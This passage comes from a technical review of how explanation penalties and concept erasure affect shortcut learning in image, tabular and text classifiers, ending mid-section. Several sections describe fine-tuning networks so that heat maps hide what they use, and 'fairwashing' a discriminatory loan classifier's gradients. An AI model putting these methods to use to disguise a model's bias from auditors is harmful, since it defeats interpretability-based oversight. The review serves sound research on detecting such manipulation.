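The heat maps highlighted the tag almost as strongly when the network didn't use it as when it did. On the dog pictures, they highlighted it slightly more strongly when the network didn't use it. Integrated gradients and two other gradient-based methods gave similar results. The absolute values are hard to interpret because some of the similarity may come from areas that are blank in both maps. The small differences between the columns are more informative, because a user would have to notice them.

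Adebayo and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM or LIME, so their results cannot establish what the leftover scores on Decoy MNIST mean. They do show that false alarms are common enough to make a control necessary. Real dependence was also missed. None of the gradient-based methods reliably revealed the blurred background in networks that depended on it, so a penalty on their explanations would have little to act on.

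Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend various dog-breed classifiers for use. Participants who didn't know what shortcut to look for did not clearly reject the faulty classifiers, whichever explanation they saw. Those who did know rejected them only when they saw scores for named concepts, such as the striped pattern. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of the pessimistic conclusion. It uses a measure from information theory and finds that explanations contain significant information about whether a network relies on a shortcut, even an unknown one. People may just be unable to extract that information by looking at heat maps.

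A newer test, *GridVQA-X* (Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues, 2026), covers networks that answer questions about pictures of colored shapes on a grid. A typical question is how many blue pentagons are to the left of the red circle. Belsare and colleagues trained two networks with the same architecture. The first network's training pictures also had blue pentagons that were not to the left of the red circle, so it had to take position into account. In the second network's training pictures, every blue pentagon was to the left, so it could count them all and ignore the red circle.

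The second network answered every question correctly on pictures like its training data, but only 49% on pictures where position mattered. It still scored 100% on questions without a spatial relation, which confirms that it had learned to ignore position. Both networks were first trained to locate the objects that a text refers to, but this did not ensure that a network used the relation between them.

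The explanation methods mostly did not distinguish the two networks. MultiViz, a gradient-based method, assigned about 44% of its importance to the relevant objects for both networks. MultiSHAP, which measures how much image regions and words matter in combination, assigned them 61.6% for the network that used position and 68.9% for the one that didn't, so a user who chose the network with the higher figure would have chosen the wrong one.

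This comparison is a somewhat unfair test of the methods, because both networks have to find the blue pentagons. Their heat maps should therefore overlap even if every explanation is accurate, and differ mainly at the red circle and the words "left of". Belsare and colleagues also criticize a method called EMAP for attributing about 60% of the shortcut network's predictive power to interaction between picture and text. But some interaction is real, since the network has to match the words "blue pentagon" to shapes in the picture.

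### Changing explanations on purpose

Researchers have also trained networks to change their explanations while keeping their behavior. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, fine-tuned three standard image networks with the usual task loss plus a term on the explanation. One version of this term is effectively an explanation penalty, since it penalizes the importance of the pixels in each image that were most important to the original network.

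The table shows the results of this version when the penalty acted on Grad-CAM. The last three columns give the share of 10,000 new images on which each method's heat map no longer highlighted the originally important pixels, by a threshold the researchers chose. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backward through the network, dividing it among each layer's inputs. The gradients are those at a late layer.

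| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Grad-CAM changed | LRP changed | Gradients changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 72.4% | 72.1% | 96.0% | 30.9% | 0.1% |
| ResNet50 | 76.1% | 74.7% | 99.9% | 5.3% | 0.3% |
| DenseNet121 | 74.4% | 73.1% | 98.3% | 1.9% | 3.7% |

Heo, Joo and Moon tested whether DenseNet121 had stopped using the marked pixels by altering pixels in order of importance and recording how quickly the class score fell. The score fell almost identically in the original and fine-tuned networks when the order came from the original heat map. With the order from the new heat map, it fell more slowly than when they altered pixels at random. The fine-tuned network was evidently still using much the same pixels. Grad-CAM hid this on nearly every image, but LRP mostly did not.

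The penalty sometimes also changed the maps of methods it did not target. When it acted on LRP instead, Grad-CAM maps also changed for 31.5% to 62.3% of the images, depending on the network. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over many noisy copies of the input, was much harder to change. Producing convincing false SmoothGrad maps lowered VGG19's top-five accuracy (the share of images for which the right class is among the network's top five) by about ten percentage points.

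Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, explain why such changes are possible. Realistic images make up only a tiny part of all possible combinations of pixel values, and are usually assumed to lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions, *d*, than the number of pixels, *D*. A classifier's outputs on the data determine its slopes along this surface, but not in the *D* − *d* directions that lead off it. Anders and colleagues prove that for any classifier and almost any desired heat map, another classifier exists with identical outputs on the whole surface and a gradient explanation close to the desired one. After rescaling, the mean squared difference between the two maps is at most *d*/*D*. If images of 784 pixels varied in only 15 independent ways, this bound would be about 0.02.

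In their example, a bank's classifier scores loan applicants by 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women. Its gradient reveals the discrimination. The bank then adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 × income. The quantity 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every real applicant, so the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, which makes gender look negligible.

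Changing an applicant's gender still reveals that the bank's predictions depend on it. Both classifiers give a probability of 73% for a man with an income of 1 in the bank's units, and 31% for a woman with the same income and taxes.

Anders and colleagues propose removing the part of the gradient that points off the data surface. In the bank example, this gives weights of about 0.90, 0.09 and 0.03 for both classifiers, so gender again has by far the largest weight. For images, however, the surface has to be estimated, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for a collection of small color photographs.

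An explanation can also change without any change to the network. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) altered a photograph of a dog so that its heat map became that of a cat. The alteration was hard to see and barely changed the network's output. This worked for all six explanation methods they tried. They trace the problem to curvature. Where a network's response bends sharply, a tiny change to the input can greatly change the gradient's direction. They prove that the change in direction is at most the largest curvature times the distance traveled along inputs with the same output. Smoothing the network's response only while computing the explanation largely restored the original maps.

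### When nobody intends to mislead

Anders and colleagues' loss for disguising a classifier closely resembles the loss that Ross and colleagues use to correct one. Both add a task term to the squared distance between an explanation and a target. Ross and colleagues set that target to zero on the masked features. The losses differ mainly in the task term. Anders and colleagues train the new classifier to reproduce the old one's outputs, including any effects of a shortcut, whereas Ross and colleagues train theirs to predict the correct labels. A network can therefore satisfy both terms of Ross and colleagues' loss by switching from the shortcut to the core feature.

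Whether a network stops using a penalized feature probably depends on how much accuracy it would lose. Heo, Joo and Moon also rewarded correct labels but penalized the pixels that had been most useful for recognizing the object. Giving those up would have greatly reduced the networks' accuracy, so training changed the heat maps instead. On Decoy MNIST, the digit alone is enough to classify nearly every image, and accuracy recovered. The skin-lesion archive is probably closer to the first case, since ignoring the patches would make its images harder to classify. An honest developer could therefore end up with a hidden shortcut there without noticing.

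In another experiment, Heo, Joo and Moon trained a classifier to predict people's incomes from census data, and LRP gave high importance to race and sex. Fine-tuning with a penalty on these two features removed them from the explanation with essentially no loss of accuracy. The researchers present this as a way for a lazy developer to hide bias, but a conscientious developer might use the same procedure to remove it. We can't tell from the accuracy or the new explanation whether the bias was hidden or removed, but we could find out by changing race or sex in the inputs and comparing the outputs.

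Anders and colleagues point out that, without a penalty, the slopes that lead off the data surface are essentially random. This makes heat maps noisy, so some importance lands on a shortcut whether or not the network uses it. A penalty suppresses that noise in the masked region, but only for the penalized method and its close relatives, as with integrated gradients on Decoy MNIST. A clean map from the penalized method is therefore weak evidence that the shortcut was removed. LRP was a better check on networks trained with a Grad-CAM penalty, but a developer would still need LRP scores from networks without the shortcut to know how much importance to expect from noise alone.

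## Dependence that moves to a different shortcut

An explanation penalty acts only on the features someone has marked. Most real datasets contain several shortcuts, and a network that can no longer use the marked one may make more mistakes because of another. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that removing known shortcuts can lead models to exploit unknown ones, and that most evaluations would miss this because they test only for known ones.

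*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) named the problem after the arcade game in which a new mole pops up whenever the player hits one. The paper tested more than a dozen methods of reducing shortcuts. Some alter the training images, some use labels identifying which shortcut each image contains, and some try to infer those labels. None penalizes explanations, so the results apply to explanation penalties only by analogy.

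### Cars with two shortcuts

For a controlled test, Li and colleagues built a dataset called UrbanCars. Each picture shows a car in the center, a background, and another object on the right. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background (such as an alley or a forest road) and the object (such as a fire hydrant or a cow) each match the type of car in 95% of the pictures. The two vary independently, so only 0.25% of the pictures, about 20 out of 8,000, have both mismatched. In the test set, all combinations are equally common.

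Worst-group accuracy would mostly reflect performance on pictures in which both shortcuts mislead, so Li and colleagues also report results for pictures in which only one does. The table shows accuracies calculated from their results for an ordinary network and three methods that use labels for a single shortcut. The methods are GroupDRO; domain-independent training, which fits a separate output layer for each value of the labeled shortcut; and subsampling, which discards pictures until the labeled shortcut no longer predicts the type of car.

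| Training | Labeled shortcut | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| GroupDRO | Object | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Domain-independent | Object | 58.1% | 97.0% | 58.4% |
| Subsampling | Object | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
| GroupDRO | Background | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Domain-independent | Background | 96.9% | 67.7% | 69.5% |
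| Subsampling | Background | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |

Every method greatly reduced errors due to the labeled shortcut but made many more errors on pictures where only the other shortcut was misleading. The largest change came from subsampling with object labels, where the drop in accuracy from familiar data to pictures with a misleading background grew from about 15 points to 60. Subsampling kept only about 800 of the 8,000 pictures, so the smaller training set may explain part of the change.

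Yet in every case, accuracy rose on pictures where both shortcuts misled. After domain-independent training with object labels, the network was about equally accurate on pictures with a misleading background whether the object matched the car (58.1%) or not (58.4%), as we would expect if it had stopped using the object. Before this training, a matching object had helped the network classify many of these pictures correctly, and a mismatched one had made them harder.

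Methods that don't need labels had similar side effects. CutMix, a general technique that pastes part of one training image into another, reduced the object gap from 11.2 to 4.8 points but raised the background gap from 15.3 to 45.0. EIIL infers groups from a partly trained network, and which shortcut it made worse depended on how long that network had trained. After one pass through the data, the network's answers agreed with the background in 82.6% of pictures and with the object in 60.6%. When EIIL used this network, the background gap shrank to 4.2 points and the object gap grew to 24.7. After two passes, both agreement rates were between 71% and 72%, and using that network gave a background gap of 21.5 points and an object gap of 6.8.

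Labeling both shortcuts largely solved the problem. With those labels, domain-independent training brought every group to within about two points of the accuracy on familiar data, although that accuracy fell to 89.0%. Li and colleagues' own method needs no labels for individual pictures, but developers have to know which types of shortcut to alter. It trains one output layer for each type of altered image and another that sets how much weight each one gets. This left gaps of 2.1 points for backgrounds, 2.7 for objects and 5.9 for both.

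### A watermark in ImageNet

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut that nobody had planted. In ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labeled photographs, many training images of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters naming a carton factory or a contact person. None of the carton images in the validation set has one, so ordinary validation could not reveal the shortcut.

ImageNet-W tests how much models rely on watermarks by adding a similar transparent watermark to every ImageNet validation image. A standard ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points across all the models in the main comparison, including some pretrained on billions of images.

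One experiment retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on altered images, then tested the model's reliance on watermarks, textures and backgrounds. Training on images with altered textures reduced the accuracy lost to unfamiliar textures from 69.4 to 64.0 points. But adding a watermark now raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. Training on images with varied backgrounds also increased the model's reliance on the watermark.

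These increases are weak evidence of a Whac-A-Mole effect. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the six-point increase on cartons is three images, and the watermark's effect on accuracy across all classes barely changed. The UrbanCars results are much stronger evidence.

### How a group can get worse

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains the effect with a linear classifier trained on examples in which some of the shortcuts have random values and so no longer predict the label. Alavi calls these shortcuts "covered"; here they are called *neutralized*. A strong enough explanation penalty would produce the same classifier, because holding a feature's weight at zero is equivalent to training without that feature.

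The model assumes that each feature either points to the correct label or to the wrong one, and that the features err independently. If a feature is right with probability *q*, its *salience* is log(*q*/(1 − *q*)). With unlimited data, logistic regression weights each feature so that it changes the score by exactly its salience, upward or downward. The classifier's margin on a group of examples is then

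*M* = *s*(core) + Σ *s*(helpful shortcuts) − Σ *s*(misleading shortcuts)

where *s* is salience and neutralized shortcuts count as zero. The formula applies to examples whose core feature points to the correct label. Alavi's Theorem 1 states that the classifier is right on the group exactly when *M* is positive.

Suppose a car's shape indicates the right label in 85% of training pictures, the background in 90% and another object in 80%. Their saliences are 1.73, 2.20 and 1.39, which give these margins.

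| Group | Nothing neutralized | Object neutralized | Background neutralized | Both neutralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither misleads | 5.32 | 3.93 | 3.12 | 1.73 |
| Only background misleads | 0.92 | −0.46 | 3.12 | 1.73 |
| Only object misleads | 2.55 | 3.93 | 0.35 | 1.73 |
| Both mislead | −1.85 | −0.46 | 0.35 | 1.73 |

Neutralizing the object lowers the margin from 0.92 to −0.46 on pictures where only the background misleads, so the classifier now gets them wrong. Its weight on the background has not grown and still corresponds to a salience of 2.20. It fails because it has lost support from the object, which happened to point to the right answer in these pictures.

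The lowest margin of any group is the core's salience minus the saliences of all the shortcuts still in use. Neutralizing another shortcut always raises this minimum, so in Alavi's model worst-group accuracy can never fall. In the example, the minimum rises from −1.85 to −0.46, but both values are negative, so worst-group accuracy stays at 0%. The classifier now fails on two groups instead of one, and if all four groups are equally common, its average accuracy drops from 75% to 50%.

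Alavi also shows that neutralizing a shortcut causes a correctly classified group to be misclassified exactly when the shortcut was helping that group and the group's margin was no larger than the shortcut's salience. Here, neutralizing the object has this effect on the group where only the background misleads, because that group's margin of 0.92 is less than the object's salience of 1.39. Neutralizing the background instead doesn't cause this error, because the group where only the object misleads has a margin of 2.55, which is more than the background's salience of 2.20.

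The classifier gets every group right once the core's salience exceeds the total salience of the remaining shortcuts. In the example, neutralizing the background alone is enough, because the core's salience (1.73) then exceeds the remaining total (1.39). A developer who can mark only a few shortcuts should start with the most salient ones. If the developer masked only the less salient object, the classifier would fail on every picture with a misleading background.

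After training neutralizes the object, the classifier relies more on the background if we measure reliance by counting changed answers, but not if we compare scores. Switching the background from helpful to misleading lowers the score by 4.39 both before and after this training. Before training, the switch changed the classifier's answer only when the object was misleading too, which happens in 20% of training pictures. Afterward, it changes the answer in every picture whose car shape indicates the right label.

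### When the remaining shortcut gains weight

The weights stay constant in this example because the features' errors are independent. If two shortcuts tend to be wrong on the same inputs, they are partly redundant, and logistic regression splits the weight between them. Neutralizing one then increases the weight on the other.

For example, suppose the background and the object each match the label in 90% of pictures. Both match in 86%, only one matches in 8%, and neither matches in 6%. Logistic regression gives each a weight of 1.33. If training neutralizes the object, the weight on the background rises to 2.20. With the same car shapes as before, the margin on pictures where only the background misleads falls by 2.20, from 1.73 to −0.46. Losing the object's support accounts for 1.33 of this drop, and the greater weight on the background accounts for the other 0.87.

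If the two shortcuts were exact copies, the unpenalized one would take over all the weight. The explanation would show no reliance on the penalized shortcut, but the classifier's answers on familiar data would not change. Caruana and colleagues warn that deleting the asthma column from the pneumonia records could cause a milder version of this problem.

Weights also grow when the core feature and all the remaining shortcuts predict the training labels perfectly. Logistic regression then has no finite best solution, and gradient descent gradually approaches the boundary that separates the classes by the widest margin. If we fix the overall size of the weights, neutralizing a shortcut increases all the other weights by the same factor, including the core feature's. Any new errors therefore again come from losing that shortcut's support.

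In a deep network, reliance on another feature can grow from almost nothing. On Ross and colleagues' color images, the network ignored the top-row rule until a penalty for using the corners made the network learn it. Their "find another explanation" procedure uses this effect deliberately. If the top-row rule had been a shortcut, the penalty would have created a new dependence. No general account explains when this happens. *MiMu* (2025), which presents a method for reducing several shortcuts at once in transformer networks, leaves the effects of interactions between shortcuts to future work.

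### Simulations and photographs

Alavi first tested the margin rule on simulated data that met its assumptions, with three or five shortcuts. With 100,000 training examples, the rule disagreed with the fitted classifier in 0.39% of cases, all of them near ties. When Alavi neutralized one more shortcut at a time, each group's accuracy changed in the predicted direction in 99.4% of 19,200 cases. But when only half of the training examples had random shortcut values, the neutralized shortcuts kept some weight, and only 35% of the predicted failures occurred. An explanation penalty that leaves a little weight on a shortcut might also have weaker side effects.

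The next test used small photographs of cats and dogs with four added shortcuts: a corner patch, a color tint, a border and a faint grating. Each matched the label in 95% of training images. An ordinary network scored 99.2% on familiar data and 0% on its worst group. Worst-group accuracy rose to 70.9% when Alavi neutralized all four shortcuts. With only some neutralized, accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points in groups where the newly neutralized shortcut had pointed to the correct label and a remaining shortcut pointed to the wrong one.

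To predict these changes, Alavi measured how much each shortcut contributed to each image's score and subtracted that amount from the image's margin. The predictions correlated at 0.85 with the actual changes in accuracy. Lost support therefore seems to explain most of the variation in this deep network too, although the result doesn't rule out that the network also relied somewhat more on the remaining shortcuts.

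One prediction failed. In a group where training had already neutralized every misleading shortcut, neutralizing another shortcut should not have changed accuracy, but accuracy fell by 8.5 points. The losses came from images in which the network misjudged the animal itself and the helpful shortcuts had corrected the error. The simple margin rule does not account for such images because it assumes that the core feature favors the correct label.

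In a version with eight shortcuts, Alavi neutralized four of them. Accuracy then fell by 42.4 points on images where only the other four shortcuts were misleading. Training the network to ignore some shortcuts did not make it ignore shortcuts in general.

For a more realistic test, Alavi built Waterbirds-2S, a version of Waterbirds with a stock-photo watermark on some images. In training, the background matched the bird type in 95% of images, and the watermark matched it in 90%. The network was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, and the results are averages over five runs.

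Neutralizing the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading, but raised it from 66.5% to 85.8% where both were. Neutralizing the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% where only the watermark was misleading, but raised it from 66.5% to 93.4% where both were. As on UrbanCars, accuracy was nearly the same whether or not the neutralized shortcut matched the label. The drops in accuracy were much smaller than on UrbanCars, probably because the pretrained network was already good at recognizing birds. With both shortcuts neutralized, worst-group accuracy was 98.2%.

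Alavi also repeated the UrbanCars experiment with several methods. One of them, JTT, gives extra weight to images that an early version of the network got wrong. It reduced the background gap from 8.3 to 1.2 points but increased the object gap from 10.1 to 16.4. The gap for images where both the background and the object were misleading fell from 61.4 to 16.5.

### Causal features that nobody listed

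A developer worried about unknown shortcuts could mark everything except the features known to matter. This would cover both the background and the object, but the mask might also cover features that determine the answer. Hong and colleagues study this problem in a linear model with known causes of the output, unlisted causes, and a shortcut. Since the developers can't tell the unlisted causes from the shortcut, they penalize the weights on both.

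In a linear model, a penalty on weights is an explanation penalty, because the derivative of the output with respect to a feature is that feature's weight. Penalizing the squared gradients of the marked features is an L2 penalty on their weights, and penalizing the absolute gradients is an L1 penalty. Since the gradient is the same for every input, it can't be small at the training points and large between them. Any remaining problem comes from what the mask covers or from how the penalty divides weight among features.

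One of Hong and colleagues' simulations shows how an L1 penalty can shift weight onto a shortcut. The output is

*y* = 4*c*₁ − 0.5*c*₂ + *u*₁ + 2*u*₂

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are known causes and *u*₁ and *u*₂ are unlisted ones. In training, the shortcut is *s* = −0.5*c*₂ + *u*₁ + 2*u*₂, so *y* = 4*c*₁ + *s* fits the data just as well. The penalized weights add up to 3 in the true formula and only 1 in the formula with the shortcut. An L1 penalty therefore moves all the weight from the unlisted causes to the shortcut. In the experiment, Hong and colleagues put all features on the same scale, which raises the shortcut's cost to 2.29, but this is still less than 3.

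An L2 penalty favors spreading weight over several features. With the same scaling, the penalty is lowest when the shortcut supplies about half of what *u*₁ and *u*₂ should contribute. Training therefore suppresses both causal features and still leaves the model dependent on the shortcut.

An L2 penalty can increase the weight on a shortcut, although Hong and colleagues' Proposition 1 states that it can only reduce it. Their proof shows a reduction for certain combinations of features but not for each feature separately. Suppose the output equals an unlisted cause *u*, and the shortcut has a correlation of 0.8 with *u*. Ordinary regression gives *u* a weight of 1 and the shortcut a weight of 0. With an L2 penalty of strength 0.1, the weights become 0.81 and 0.14, so the penalty creates a dependence on the shortcut.

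Their experiments also contradict the proposition. In one series, they increased the correlation between the shortcut and an unlisted cause, then removed that correlation from the test data. The table shows some of the resulting mean squared errors.

| Correlation in training | No penalty | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
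| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1.32 |
| 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.48 |

At a correlation of 0.15 or more, the L2 penalty was worse than no penalty. The L1 penalty worked perfectly up to 0.33 and then stopped helping. This sudden failure makes sense because, under an L1 penalty, the model moves weight to the shortcut as soon as doing so lowers the total loss.

Hong and colleagues recommend standardizing all features to mean 0 and variance 1. They show that an L1 penalty on all three weights removes a shortcut *s* = *δ*₁*c* + *δ*₂*u*, with positive coefficients, if *δ*₁ + *δ*₂ is at most 1, and they argue that standardizing makes this sum exactly 1. But if *c* and *u* are uncorrelated, standardizing makes the *squares* of the coefficients add up to 1. Two equal coefficients would then be 0.71 each and add up to 1.41, so the penalty would favor the shortcut.

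Only one type of penalty worked in all three of Hong and colleagues' linear simulations. It penalizes each feature in inverse proportion to its estimated causal effect on the output. The researchers set these estimates by hand, at 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for everything else, so the penalty on the shortcut was a thousand times as strong. This was close to giving the model an exact mask.

On real data, the penalties worked when the known features contained enough information. Hong and colleagues trained models to classify handwritten digits as low or high, using training images whose color indicated the answer. Moderate penalties restored performance on digits with the colors reversed. They also trained models to tell whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, with negation words as the shortcut. Penalties strong enough to reduce the weight on negation also made the predictions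 worse, probably because they suppressed other useful features.

When the shortcut depended only on known causes, which are exempt from the L1 and L2 penalties, all the methods worked in the linear model but failed on the same data in a small neural network. In the network, the penalty applied to the first-layer weights, which do not equal the gradient of the output as they do in a linear model. Training can shrink these weights and enlarge those in later layers, which lowers the penalty but leaves the output just as sensitive to the shortcut.

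## Dependence that changes its form inside the network

For a shortcut that no mask can isolate, such as a color cast, developers can instead penalize a concept direction in a layer's activations. They only have to label which images contain the shortcut, not where it is. They can also delete the direction. But a single direction may not capture everything the layer encodes about the shortcut, and the direction can change if earlier layers keep training.

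### Penalizing a concept direction

Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2024), in *From Hope to Safety*, add this term to the loss:

*L* = ( ∇ₐ *f*(*a*) · *h* )²

Here *a* is the list of activations at a chosen layer, *f* is the rest of the network and *h* is the concept direction. The term is zero if a slight move along *h* leaves the output unchanged. If *f* is linear, moving any distance along *h* then has no effect. If *f* has several layers, the guarantee holds only close to the training examples, as with input gradients. The method, RR-ClArC, freezes every layer up to the chosen one so that *h* keeps its meaning during training.

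The choice of *h* can determine whether the penalty removes the shortcut. Suppose a layer holds the two numbers *s* + *n* and *n*, where *s* is the shortcut and *n* is unrelated noise. Changing the shortcut moves only the first number, so the concept direction is (1, 0). But the best linear probe for *s* subtracts the second number from the first to cancel the noise, so its direction is (1, −1). A penalty on the probe's direction forces the output to weight both numbers equally, which makes it proportional to *s* + 2*n* and so still dependent on the shortcut. A penalty on the concept direction makes the output depend only on *n*.

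Dreyer and colleagues therefore compute *h* from the covariance between the activations and the shortcut's label, which gives the same direction as the difference between the average activations with and without the shortcut. To check this direction, they added known shortcuts to images and measured how the activations changed. In one standard network, the cosine similarity between *h* and the average change was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.6 for directions from several kinds of linear probe.

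They then fine-tuned networks on four datasets. Three had artificial shortcuts: a message hidden in the lowest bits of skin images, extra brightness in hand X-rays and a timestamp on everyday photographs. In the fourth, celebrities with visible collars were rarely blond. The table shows accuracy for one network, VGG-16.

| Shortcut | Clean images, ordinary | Clean images, RR-ClArC | Shortcut present, ordinary | Shortcut present, input-gradient penalty | Shortcut present, RR-ClArC |
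|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden message | 76.2% | 74.3% | 34.9% | 42.8% | 57.0% |
| Brightness | 78.8% | 78.8% | 49.8% | 49.8% | 77.7% |
| Timestamp | 68.7% | 68.5% | 43.5% | 49.6% | 62.6% |
| Collar | 93.7% | 93.6% | 82.8% | 91.2% | 92.6% |

The input-gradient penalty did not help with the brightness shortcut, because a mask for brightness has to cover the whole image. RR-ClArC nearly solved this problem. It can also target a single class, so that a network stops using timestamps to recognize a fish but can still use them to recognize a digital clock.

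A network can score well on the concept direction and still rely on the concept, as happened with the hidden message. Dreyer and colleagues measured how often a small move along *h* raised the class score on images with the message. This share fell from 84% to 49%, close to the 50% they expect from a network that doesn't use the message, but the message still lowered the network's accuracy by 17 points. The measure doesn't account for the size of each effect, and *h* may have captured only part of how the network represents the message.

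### Deleting a concept direction

Projection subtracts each activation's component along a direction, so later layers receive nothing along it. In the example, projecting out (1, 0) leaves (0, *n*), which contains no trace of the shortcut. Projecting out the probe's direction, (1, −1), leaves *s*/2 + *n* in both coordinates, which a new linear probe can still use to detect the shortcut.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) introduce LEACE, a method that makes the smallest change to activations that prevents every linear probe from predicting a concept better than a constant guess. They prove that linear probes are limited in this way exactly when the average activation is the same with and without the concept. One direction of the proof uses the fact that, for any convex loss, replacing each activation with its group's average cannot raise a linear probe's expected loss. If the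 two averages are equal, this replacement makes all the examples identical, so the probe can only make a constant guess.

The formula is

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺ *P* *W* (*x* − *μ*)

where *μ* is the average activation and *W* rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. *P* projects onto the direction that is correlated with the concept after this rescaling, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. In effect, LEACE estimates how much of the concept each activation contains and subtracts that amount along the concept direction. In the example it turns (*s* + *n*, *n*) into (*n*, *n*), which preserves more than projection does. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that ordinary deletion of the concept direction is the special case of LEACE in which the activations have mean zero and already vary equally and independently in all directions.

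Belrose and colleagues note that a network cannot use a concept that no probe can detect, provided the probes are expressive enough compared with the network. Linear probes meet this condition only if the layers above are linear too.

### Information that no linear probe can detect

The first section described a layer that holds *r* and *rs*, where *s* is +1 or −1 for the shortcut and *r* is an independent random sign. Both numbers average zero with or without the shortcut, so LEACE changes nothing. But their product is *s*, which four ordinary network units are enough to recover:

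*s* = ½ [ max(0, *a* + *b*) + max(0, −*a* − *b*) − max(0, *a* − *b*) − max(0, *b* − *a*) ]

with *a* = *r* and *b* = *rs*.

Now suppose the layer holds three numbers, *s*, *r* and *rs*, and the output is the product of the last two. The concept direction is (1, 0, 0). The output's gradient along this direction is zero everywhere, so any penalty on it is zero, even one that measures the effect of large changes. Deleting the direction doesn't affect the output either. Yet the output equals *s*, so adding or removing the shortcut always reverses the output.

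In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much information real networks retain in such nonlinear forms. They applied LEACE to the activations of four large image networks on celebrity photographs, then trained new probes to detect attributes such as high cheekbones. Linear probes averaged an AUC of 0.54 to 0.55 on new images, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, but small neural network probes still reached 0.86 to 0.90. The image networks were frozen, so this information was already in nonlinear form before the deletion.

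Their results on chest X-rays show a different problem that arises when the concept is correlated with the label. They treated a chest tube as the concept to delete and a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, as the diagnosis to keep. About 88% of patients with a tube had a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of the others. Suppose a linear score averages 1 for patients with a pneumothorax and 0 for those without, whether or not they have a tube. Patients with tubes then average 0.88 and the others 0.11. LEACE requires these two averages to be equal, so a linear score that still distinguishes the diagnoses must average differently for patients with the same diagnosis depending on whether they have a tube.

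This happened in practice. Before LEACE, a linear classifier detected pneumothorax more easily in patients with tubes than in those without. Afterward, it detected pneumothorax more easily in patients without tubes, and its AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.73. The classifier had probably come to treat the tube as evidence against pneumothorax, although He and colleagues did not test this by adding or removing tubes. A variant of LEACE that equalizes the averages separately within each diagnosis kept the AUC at 0.87. Researchers can also avoid the conflict by computing the direction from images in which the concept and the label are unrelated.

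### Penalties on a frozen network

Fel and colleagues work at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in showing that training on internal concepts works. Their paper covers image classifiers and language models. Fel and colleagues penalize the square of an attribution score for a concept direction *v*. They compare seven scores, including these four:

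- *Gradient*: the slope of the output along *v*.
- *Gradient × Input*: that slope times the activation's component along *v*.
- *Deletion*: the change in output after removing that component.
- *Shuffle*: the change in output after replacing the component with that of another example.

If the activations are fixed and the output is linear with weights *w*, each squared score averages to a positive constant times (*w* · *v*)². All seven penalties then lead to the same solutions, as long as some classifier with *w* · *v* = 0 fits the training data as well as any other.

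They tested this on their own version of Waterbirds, where the background matched the bird type in all 2,066 training images. They estimated *v* from 64 other birds, each shown on both land and water, without giving the network the bird types. With a frozen DINOv2, a large pretrained image network, all seven penalties brought worst-group accuracy above 94%. The 64 pairs supplied information that the training images lacked. If developers also labeled the bird types, they could retrain the last layer on the same pairs, so a fair test would compare the penalties with other ways of using such images.

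Here too, results depended on whether the penalty used a concept direction or a probe's direction. In one comparison, penalizing the concept direction, computed as a difference of averages, gave a worst-group accuracy of about 90%, while penalizing the direction of a logistic probe gave about 80%. A direction chosen only to separate the two backgrounds as well as possible gave 61 to 63%.

Other experiments used features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Fel and colleagues trained a classifier on ImageNet photographs to recognize golf balls by the tee when one was visible and by the ball otherwise. When a tee was visible, masking it lowered the golf-ball score by about 27%, while masking the ball lowered it by about 7%. Without a tee, the classifier depended on the ball. They also trained one chainsaw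 classifier to rely on the saw and another on nearby wood. Masking confirmed that both had learned the intended dependence, so the penalties changed what the classifiers used and not only their explanations. The wood classifier also shows that the method can install a shortcut as well as remove one.

The chest X-ray experiment is less convincing. In its 1,152 training images, every patient with a pneumothorax had a chest drain and no other patient did. A classifier on a frozen medical network scored 33.3% on its worst group, compared with 56.0% when trained on balanced data. Penalties on a drain direction closed most of this gap. Fel and colleagues then had the language model Claude Opus 5.5 pick out suspicious features from a set of 120 autoencoder features. It was told to look for tubes in one version and for anything that was not evidence of pneumothorax in another. Penalties on eight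 directions built from these features matched or exceeded the balanced classifier in several cases.

But guessing between two diagnoses would give 50% accuracy, so even the balanced classifier was hardly useful on its worst group. Each test group contained only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four points. The search for suspicious features also relied indirectly on drain labels. The language model never saw any, but Fel and colleagues built the directions from 600 images that they had balanced by diagnosis and drain.

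### When the network can move the shortcut

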